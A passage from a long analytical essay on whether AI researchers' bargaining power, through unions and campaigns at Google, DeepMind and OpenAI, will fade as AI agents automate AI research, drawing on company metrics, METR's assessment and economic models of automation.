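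So Liguori achieved more by disclosing the clause than by withholding her work. British law protects whistleblowers only if they meet certain conditions, and a researcher with a lifelong ban in her contract may not want to find out in court whether she does. If Google removes the ban from existing contracts, its staff, including those it might later replace with AI agents, will find it easier to speak out.

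#### Acting before automation

The DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn think they should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. They believe their position is currently strong because DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing staff, and the technology changes so fast that a new employee's training might be out of date before it was finished. Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she left, thinks companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT.

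AI researchers are right to worry about what companies will claim about AI agents, as well as what the agents can do. Executives decide whether to give in to a strike threat based on how much damage they expect the strike to do. If they overestimate their agents, they may refuse even though they still need the researchers, and discover their mistake only after a damaging strike. The researchers might still win, but only after striking and going without pay. As long as everyone agrees that researchers are hard to replace, the threat alone may be enough.

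A union could also preserve some influence for longer than individual researchers could. For example, an agreement on redundancies might still bind Google after its AI agents had improved. But the organisers have to win such an agreement first, and Google has little reason to limit its freedom to automate if it expects its bargaining position to get stronger every year.

### Why some campaigns worked

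The cases differ in how many people took part, what their employer stood to lose, and who else wanted the same result.

| Campaign | Who took part | What the employer risked | Powerful support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Thousands of Google staff | Its reputation and some employees | None obvious | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Over 90% of staff | Almost its whole workforce | Altman and Microsoft | Altman returned |
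| Nimbus protests, 2024 | A small part of Google's staff | Disruption to its offices | None obvious | Google fired about 50 people |
| Military-use letters, 2026 | About 1,100, then over 600 | Some embarrassment | None at Google or OpenAI that had much effect | Both companies signed |
| Lifelong clause, 2026 | Liguori and dozens of colleagues | Its reputation | None obvious | Google changed new contracts |

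The number of signatures clearly mattered at OpenAI, where so many people signed that the company could not have continued without them. It explains less about the other cases. Nearly 1,000 Google employees failed to stop the Pentagon deal, whereas Liguori and a few dozen colleagues got new contracts changed. Executives at a company of Google's size can learn from a thousand signatures that many people object, but not how many would leave.

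Leaving is also harder for some researchers than it was for OpenAI's staff. Windows Central reports that some DeepMind employees have agreements that bar them from joining a rival for up to a year after they leave, on full pay. Google says it uses these agreements selectively. A former employee asked who would want to hire someone who could not start for a year, which is "forever in AI". During that year, researchers' knowledge of the field quickly becomes out of date.

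Rival companies can strengthen researchers' bargaining position by offering them jobs, as Microsoft did in 2023. They can also weaken it by being willing to do the work that researchers refuse. By May 2026 the Pentagon had so many willing suppliers that it would have lost little if Google had withdrawn, while Google would have lost a customer. Lovely replies that the other suppliers also depend on workers, who might follow an example set at Google. That is possible, but the letter that Google and OpenAI staff signed together did not stop either company.

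Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and lost little else. In 2026 executives could see that the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor. Even if Google's researchers had been as hard to replace as in 2018, they would have needed a much stronger threat to get the same result.

Current and former Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the technology industry had weakened their bargaining power. These other explanations make the failures of 2026 weak evidence that automation has already reduced researchers' leverage.

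### Do researchers win only when someone powerful agrees with them?

A sceptic could argue from this history that AI researchers have hardly any power of their own. OpenAI's staff won with Microsoft's backing. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon because its chief executive wanted to. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted the leaders of several companies, but it didn't ask them to give anything up. Executives at Google and OpenAI signed a contract they wanted even though their staff opposed it.

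An earlier episode at DeepMind also supports this reading. Its founders were about as hard to replace as anyone in the field. They had sold the company to Google in 2014 on conditions that included a ban on military use, and in 2017 they tried to regain their independence. According to the *New York Times* account that Lovely quotes, Google instead raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

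Maven is the clearest exception. Google withdrew from a contract it wanted, although no powerful ally of the researchers forced it to. The change to the lifelong clause is a much smaller exception. In both cases the company had little to lose by giving way. This suggests a narrower conclusion than the sceptic's, that researchers can win small concessions by themselves but have won major ones only with powerful help. The bargaining formula predicts roughly this for people who rarely threaten to stop work.

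The sceptic also assumes that executives form their views independently of their staff. The ZNetwork writer quotes Amodei as saying that his employees would rather give up the Pentagon's business than accept uses that undermine democratic values. Outsiders can't tell whether Amodei refused partly because he expected researchers to leave if he signed, or mentioned his employees to support a decision he had already made. Executives may also drop plans because they expect researchers to object, which lets researchers win without a campaign. The public record probably leaves out many such cases, so it may make researchers look weaker than they are.

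The DeepMind ballot could lead to a better test of researchers' leverage. Google has already refused to recognise the unions voluntarily, and no powerful party has taken their side on military contracts. If researchers struck over the right to refuse military work and Google gave in, they would have won an expensive concession from an unwilling employer without a powerful ally, which no earlier campaign did.

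## How much AI research do AI systems do now?

AI agents now write nearly all new code at Anthropic, so the DeepMind employees who want to unionise before automation weakens their position may have little time. But writing code is only part of research, and a company can automate it and still need people for the rest.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), divides AI research into execution, review and decision-making. Execution means doing research tasks, such as writing code and preparing training data. Review means checking what agents produce and watching them for harmful behaviour. Decision-making means choosing questions and experiments, and authorising steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as a large training run. The report calls the transfer of all this work to AI agents "handoff". Handoff is complete once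 agents develop their own successors with no human involvement.

Suppose a researcher sets the direction by asking whether a new mix of training data would make a model better at chemistry. One AI agent executes the test by writing and running the code, and another reviews the work for mistakes. A research director then authorises using the new mix in the next large training run. The company has automated most of the labour, but it still depends on the researcher and the director.

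The report also uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0 ("automation level 0") AI plays no part, and at AL1 and AL2 it only assists. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At AL4, "AI leads", an agent does most of a task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and corrects the agent and approves the result. AL5 is full autonomy. A company that reaches AL4 may need fewer researchers, but it still needs some who can tell when an agent has gone wrong.

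### What the companies count

Most public numbers come from the AI companies. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* the same month and a second report with the same title in November. The source for Google DeepMind is a news report, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

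| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 90% in November | Code merged into the company's codebase that its AI model, Claude, wrote |
| Anthropic | About 30,000 in August | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time |
| Anthropic | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Research work that AI "leads" |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in November, 3.1 in mid-August | Eight-hour days of agent running time per human workday |
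| OpenAI | 46% in November | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without human help |
| Google DeepMind | About 88% in October | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute |

None of these figures measures AI's share of the value of the research. The code figure records who wrote the code, but a person may have decided what the code should do, rejected several versions and worked out why another failed. After Anthropic reported in June that the figure for May was over 80%, a widely shared post misread it and claimed that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* pointed out that the figure is a share of code, not of engineers.

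Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, has tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much AI speeds up its researchers. The answer depends on how much the rest of their work limits them. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half on other work, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Even if AI wrote all her code instantly, she could at most double her output, because the other work would then fill her day. If her output much more than doubles, either AI is also speeding up her other work or she is producing code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

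Anthropic's 30,000 agents outnumber its staff several times over, but they may not all be working at once. Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic study, which found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 includes waiting agents, only about 6,000 would be working at a given moment.

The 26% figure is the most relevant to replacement, because it concerns how much people still have to do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. The figure therefore depends on an AI system's assessment of AI systems' contribution, and on written records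 that probably capture bug fixes better than ideas people had away from their desks.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how much the agents improved. Over 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, so more than 60% is at AL3, just below the threshold. With so much work there, a modest improvement in the agents can move a lot of it above the threshold. For the same reason, the figure could rise sharply again.

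OpenAI's figure of 5.7 is a ratio of running time. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, argued that the earlier figure of 3.1 does not show a threefold speed-up, because it does not count discoveries, successful experiments or better models. Ten agents that spend eight hours failing to fix the same bug add ten workdays. Running time can also understate what agents achieve. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with about 10,000 coordinated agents in 88 hours. That is about 110,000 eight-hour workdays, but this total does not measure the value of the proof.

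### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", based on its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This claim is about what the system can do, not how often it succeeds or how much help it needs. In six months of OpenAI's own data, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

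By November agents could finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, but their results varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). An engineer who watches training runs overnight might therefore be much easier to replace than one who makes models run efficiently.

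Agents appear to be replacing some of the help researchers gave each other. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support also declined, and OpenAI does not think the questions moved to another channel run by people. These declines are better evidence of substitution than a count of agents, because they show that people now do less of this work.

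### Google DeepMind's different picture

Anthropic's 90% is the share of code written by AI, while Google DeepMind's 88% is the share of code changes steered by a person. The two figures are compatible because a person can steer a change without typing any of it, by telling an agent what to change and correcting its first attempt. AI also wrote most of Google's production code, but only about 12% of code changes went through without a person steering them. Anthropic has not published an equivalent figure.

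The companies differ on how much their AI progress has sped up. In October Google reported no significant acceleration. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the previous trend, but the company credited more compute and organisational investment. A few weeks later, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

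Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps build its successors, a definition that can include coding tools under human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and concludes, "We are not there yet." The interview doesn't show that Google's agents had taken over the research, though they may have improved between October and late November.

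### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The companies choose what to measure and publish, so outside checks are especially valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most extensive so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment for the assessment.

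One estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

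Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work such as choosing a research direction.

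METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

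Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible. But the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and its analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can argue about the benchmark trend, but they must trust METR on the finding that bears most directly on automation. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

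Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In the public version of its August risk report, it described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

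#### How much extra work does a doubling take?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice as much research work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. If each source contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra estimates the necessary speed-up at roughly two to three times.

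Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments follows its previous trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Easy improvements run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, and calls it very uncertain.

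Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's estimate of ten. But people who use AI also take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped, so a researcher can do twelve times as much work without producing twelve times as much value. Cotra's estimate describes researchers who think, read and write as if they had ten days for every day that passes. People are still involved in all of the work, so her estimate doesn't measure replacement either.

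### What people still decide

According to OpenAI, people still choose what its research focuses on and which findings to follow up, and they make the final decision on whether to expand, halt or release a system. Pistillo and colleagues also find that decision-making is the least automated of the three functions. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still give major approvals. Review is much more automated, and people now look at only a tiny fraction of what agents do.

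High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced for researchers. That share may understate the agents' influence over the company's direction, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for the project may take thousands of lines.

People already make a smaller share of the decisions in some AI research projects. In one at Anthropic, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction.

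Pistillo and colleagues go too far, however, when they treat the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions over to AI. As they write elsewhere in the report, people still give the consequential approvals. At AL4, a person still makes the request and approves the result. An agent that leads work to speed up a piece of code makes many small technical decisions, but it doesn't decide whether to release the model.

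An average can hide how AI's share of the work varies between projects. If AI leads 26% of a company's AI research, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a few projects and almost none in the others. In the first case, every project still needs its researchers. In the second, the company could already do without most of the people in a few areas.

Companies also have a strong reason to automate whatever people still do. If agents cut nine weeks of a ten-week project to almost nothing, the remaining week of human decisions takes up nearly all the time left, and halving it would nearly double the project's speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the sessions that wait for human input suggest that it already applies at Anthropic. But companies care about more than speed, and executives may be willing to wait a day for a trusted scientist's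 opinion before they commit thousands of chips to a months-long training run.

### When might full automation arrive?

Several forecasts put full or nearly full automation of AI research within about two years. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in his newsletter Import AI a 60% chance that AI research would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

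OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that can work under human supervision. Pistillo and colleagues cite this target when they write that companies expect to complete Handoff between 2027 and 2028, but a supervised researcher would not meet their definition, which leaves no role for people. Such a system could still have a large effect on AI researchers' leverage if a few supervisors could replace a large research staff.

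Todd's extrapolation relies on a very short record, since AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work as recently as February. It also assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work that agents took over first. The results on complex inference code give some reason to doubt that, and tasks whose results are hard to judge may take even longer to automate. Adding more agents will not help much if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Companies or governments could also decide to keep people involved even after agents can work without them.

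But sceptics about the pace of automation have recently had to revise their forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Clark's estimate seems reasonable as the chance that agents will be able to do the whole job by his date, but the chance that a company will let them do it with nobody in charge is probably lower.

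### Is premise 2 true yet?

The second premise was that AI systems will come to do the researchers' work. At Anthropic and OpenAI they already do much of the engineers' work, though usually with a person directing or correcting them. They do much less of the scientists' work, which is choosing what to try and judging whether it succeeded. Anthropic found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the company's research that it measured. Google DeepMind seems to be further behind, or at least to apply a stricter standard.

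AI systems now do some of the work of carrying out AI research, and their share has grown very quickly, but people still make most of the decisions. It seems more likely than not that by the end of 2028 AI agents at the leading companies will do most research tasks with only light supervision.

The most useful figure for judging researchers' bargaining power would be how long a company's research could continue if they stopped work, but no company has published it. A company whose agents write 90% of the code might last for months without its staff, or its agents might run out of useful instructions within a week. Anthropic's idle sessions suggest that a strike would do serious damage for now, because many of the agents would finish their current tasks and then wait for instructions.

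## Does partial automation weaken researchers or strengthen them?

Agents at Anthropic spend much of their time waiting for people, so the company may depend more on the researchers who instruct them than it did before it used agents. But it also needs fewer people to do the same amount of research. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the work AI does, how much more research the company wants, and how many people can do the remaining work.

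### The last tenth of the work

Amdahl's law limits what a company can gain by speeding up only part of a job. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of human work, and AI learns to do 900 of them in almost no time. People still need 100 hours for the rest, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. Staff can now finish ten projects in the hours they used to spend on one, so ten times as much output depends on each hour they work. The maximum speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share of the work), or twofold at 50%, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%.

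If automation makes researchers ten times as productive, a company that wants ten times as much research still needs all its staff, and it would lose ten times as much research in a one-day strike as before. But a company that is content with its old output needs only a tenth of the human hours. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, higher productivity can likewise raise employment or wages for workers in general if demand for their output grows at least as fast, but firms may cut jobs or pay if it doesn't.

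Frontier AI companies are racing each other, so they probably want far more research than they can do now, but they may not have enough chips to do it. Cotra's square-root formula implies that ten times the labour yields only about 3.2 times the discoveries unless compute for experiments also grows. Without that extra compute, an hour of human work would be worth about three times as much as before, rather than ten times.

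Once AI can do the last 100 hours too, the value of a human hour falls towards the cost of the AI that can replace it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) quote a former researcher at a frontier AI company who thought that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, a researcher who earns $1 million would have to take a 90% pay cut to compete with AI. Her value could rise for years and then collapse when AI learns the last part of her job.

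Amdahl's law shows how much research progress depends on an hour of human work, but not what the company has to pay for that hour. If a company has 1,000 researchers who are equally good at the work AI can't do, but needs only 100 of them, each of the 100 has 900 possible replacements. Their work is very valuable, but they have little leverage because they are not scarce. Partial automation strengthens researchers only if few people can do the work that AI can't.

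### When one bad step ruins the rest

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although almost everything else on board worked. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the idea that one faulty part can ruin the whole in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). In his theory, output is the product of the quality of each component, not the sum, according to The Scaffold's newsletter article *the work that remains*.

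Suppose an experiment has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A researcher does one step and her colleagues do the other nine, each with 80% reliability. If she raises her own reliability from 80% to 99%, the chance that the experiment works rises from 10.7% to 13.3%. If AI does the other nine steps with 99% reliability, the same improvement raises the chance from 73.1% to 90.4%, a gain nearly seven times as large.

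*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. If she has ten tasks and a 40-hour week, she can give each four hours. If AI takes over nine, she can spend the whole week on the tenth and do it much better. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because it multiplies the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. Partial automation might also delay full automation, since an agent that can beat what she does in four hours may not beat what she does in a week.

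In the same model, companies may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, even if AI improves smoothly. A researcher's AI agents could get better every month without affecting her job, and then take over half her tasks at once.

A researcher could also lose tasks that she does better than AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model production as a sequence of steps. They show that a firm may do best to give AI several consecutive steps, including some that people do better. They also find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones.

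In AI research, one agent might run an experiment, a scientist might choose what to try next, and another agent might set that up. If the agents have to wait a day for each choice, the company may prefer an agent that makes slightly worse choices in a minute. The idle sessions at Anthropic are therefore a sign of researchers' leverage, but they also give the company a reason to remove that leverage.

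### A team that grows and then shrinks

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models how AI changes the size of an academic laboratory. The laboratory has one leader, whose judgement and attention are limited, and employs other researchers to carry out the work. As AI improves, the work gets cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it. But AI also does a larger share of the work. The size of the team, apart from the leader, depends on both:

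team members = amount of work × share of the work that people do

Fourie proves that this number rises at most once and falls at most once as AI improves. The turning point depends on two quantities. One is r, the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of having a person do it. The other is β, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output the laboratory gains from doing more work under the same leader. If the team does peak, AI's share of the tasks at that point is:

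share at the peak = (β − r) ÷ (β × (1 − r))

Fourie's benchmark values are β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, which happens to match the former researcher's guess about compute and salaries. With these values, the peak is at about 93%. The table applies the same values to a laboratory that starts with ten team members, assuming that AI can eventually do all their tasks.

| Share of tasks AI does | Team members |
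|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 80% | 48 |
| 93% | 65 |
| 98% | 42 |
| 99% | 25 |
| 100% | 0 |

The laboratory's staff grows more than sixfold, then falls to zero as AI takes over the last 7% of the tasks. At the peak, the laboratory does nearly 90 times as much work as it did at the start. Few universities would pay for that much work, so the rise and fall in staff is more believable than the size of the rise.

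Fourie also tries a range of values, which gives a median peak at 91% and a 90% interval from 75% to 97%. He forecasts that teams whose work AI can do completely will peak in size in early 2027, or in mid-2028 if he allows time for adoption. But if adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of tasks, teams peak in only about half of his simulations. Data through 2025 show no effect of AI on team size, but he did not expect one that early because few researchers were using coding agents yet.

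The peak may never come if some tasks always need a person. With the benchmark values, a team keeps its long-run size if the share of such tasks is above 7.4%. AI research involves little physical work, so most of that share would have to come from rules or from the companies' own caution. A law requiring a person to approve each large training run would reserve far less of the work than that, but a law requiring a person to read every code change might reserve enough.

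#### Would the model fit an AI company?

Fourie's model would fit a frontier AI company only if the leaders' judgement stayed scarce and human. In the model, one researcher remains in charge even under full automation, but AI companies are trying to automate judgement too.

The company would also need to benefit from extra work about as much as Fourie's laboratory does. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce that benefit and so lower β. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the peak would come when AI did 74% of the tasks.

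Finally, the prices of people and AI would have to stay roughly constant, which is hard to reconcile with billion-dollar pay offers. Fourie's model holds these prices fixed, so it predicts how many researchers a laboratory employs but not what they can bargain for. Stole and Zwiebel's model implies that a research team could grow while its members lost bargaining power.

### What pay and hiring show so far

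Anthropic appears to be still growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that its staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), its engineers were by then shipping eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic evidently used the gain to do more work rather than employ fewer people.

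But the headcount includes everyone from salespeople to lawyers, and the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Its research staff may have grown much more slowly than its sales staff.

Pay is also very high. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates from the company's November filing that the average employee cost it about $107,000 a month. IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), relaying a Business Insider story about the same filing, reports that stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarterly total. The value of that stock depends on what investors think of Anthropic, so the high pay partly reflects their enthusiasm.

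Anthropic's staff costs fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to 15% of it in the first nine months of 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that staff lost bargaining power, because Anthropic had little revenue in 2023, and a smaller share of a much larger income can still mean higher pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find the same pattern in whole economies, and estimate that labour's falling share of output accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

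Spending on agents would be better evidence that the company is replacing people. Anthropic says it now spends more on internal AI use than on staff, but *KI vor Menschen?* (2026), a German news report, calls this an accounting trick.

#### What happens when employees can sell their shares

Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that employees' holdings were worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

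A researcher who has sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign over a military contract. That wealth improves her fallback in the bargaining formula, so her position could get stronger for a few years even as AI makes her easier to replace. She may also lose interest in bargaining and retire.

#### Senior and junior researchers

The largest offers go to very few people. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year, in September 2026. Such offers show how much a company will pay for people it considers exceptional, but they reveal little about its other engineers.

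There is less evidence about junior researchers. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, quotes Amodei as saying in November 2024 that Anthropic had focused on "senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast". AI agents could do little research then, so they probably don't explain this preference, though they may since have become another reason for it.

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) studies workers who can do each task themselves or give it to a machine. In many of its cases, inequality between workers first falls and then rises as the machine improves. This makes sense if a mediocre coding agent mostly helps weak programmers, while an excellent one leaves an advantage only to people who can do something it can't. Junior researchers might therefore gain from AI at first and later fall far behind.

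Fourie raises the longer-term problem that researchers may learn judgement by doing the work AI is taking over. If companies stop hiring juniors, fewer people will become experienced enough to direct research. That would keep today's senior researchers scarce for longer and make them harder to replace, at least until AI systems have good judgement too.

### What researchers said about being replaced

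Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier AI companies and four who had left them. The loss of jobs or relevance came up in only six interviews. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that automating AI research would make other AI risks worse.

A professor made the bluntest comment about jobs, saying that companies would not need so many researchers and that "you become irrelevant". The professor also expected that once people became the bottleneck in research, companies would try to remove them from it.

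Researchers at the companies described similar changes without talking about their own careers. One said that once models could evaluate their own answers, human time would "drop out" as a constraint. Another compared automated AI research to an increase in the supply of labour, which an economist would expect to lower the wages of existing researchers, including the speaker.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. If either group is right, researchers who choose what to work on will keep their leverage longer than those who mainly write code.

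These interviews are weak evidence about how secure researchers feel. They covered automation and its risks in general, so a participant might have worried about her job without mentioning it. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The interviews also took place before agents did much research independently.

### Is researchers' power near its peak?

Lovely wrote in May 2026 that AI workers' power was near its peak, citing billion-dollar pay packages and the union drive at DeepMind. These are signs of two different kinds of power. The pay packages show that companies badly want a few individuals, while a union has power only if the company depends on a large part of its workforce.

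Suppose that AI does nine-tenths of the work at a company with 1,000 researchers, and that only 100 of them can do the rest. Those 100 could stop almost all the research by striking, with or without the other 900. The workforce as a whole can still stop the research, but a strike would have little effect unless the 100 took part, so the company will make its best offers to them.

Ordinary researchers therefore have the most leverage when AI can do most of their work. A few senior people may keep gaining leverage until AI can do their work too, and then lose it very quickly. Lovely's timing is probably right for the workforce but too early for senior researchers.

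This difference matters because of how he thinks researchers should use their power. He thinks executives break promises that become inconvenient, so employees have to make giving in to the government worse for a company than resisting it. If only a few senior people can do that, a union that fails to recruit them will have little leverage, however many members it has.

It is hard to tell how close the peak is, even for the workforce. AI writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, which would put the company near the peak in Fourie's model, but it leads only 26% of the research work, which would put the company far below it. The lower figure fits his model better, because he counts tasks that AI takes over from people, and at Anthropic people still closely direct most of the work. But the share of research work that AI leads was under 1% in February, so the company could reach the peak within a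 year or two.

Differences between companies may delay the decline in bargaining power, since an engineer Anthropic no longer needs may still be valuable to a rival that has automated less. The bargaining power of staff at the leading companies seems more likely to peak between now and the end of 2027 than later.

Several kinds of data could show that the peak has passed, though each could also change for other reasons.

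| What to measure | Sign that leverage has fallen | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Value of pay offers on the day companies make them | Offers shrink while the company keeps growing | Investors lose confidence in AI |
| Number of research staff | It falls while the company does more research | The company needs money for chips |
| Vacancies | The company stops replacing people who leave | General cost-cutting |
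| Paid leave that keeps people from joining rivals | The company stops paying for it | Courts or new laws restrict it |
| Progress after a team leaves | Models improve as fast as before | The team had already finished its main work |

Companies would have to publish these figures separately for senior and junior researchers. Otherwise, a few very large offers could keep average pay rising while most of the staff lost their bargaining power. Now that Anthropic is a public company, it will have to report its staff costs regularly, but a single total covering salespeople and scientists would not show much about either group.

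Departures would be the most direct test, because they show what a company loses when researchers stop working for it. One resignation wouldn't show much. But if twenty senior researchers left together to start a company, and their old employer's models kept improving at the same rate, other executives would have good reason to doubt that they needed their own senior researchers.

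## Would power pass to whoever controls computing power and deployment?

If twenty senior researchers left a company together, they would take their knowledge but not the agents, the unreleased models or the chips. The company would lose much of its research workforce if people did most of the research, but it would keep most of it if agents did, because the agents run on chips that the company controls.

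Agents are also much easier to reassign than people. A research director who wants a hundred scientists to drop a safety project and work on coding has to persuade them, and some may refuse or resign. With agents, she only has to move compute from one project to the other.

### What owners can withhold

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that owning an asset gives power because the owner can stop others from using it. An employer who owns the machines can dismiss one worker and keep the machines running with the others. A customer who hires an independent firm can't do that, because ending the contract means losing the firm's machines along with its workers.

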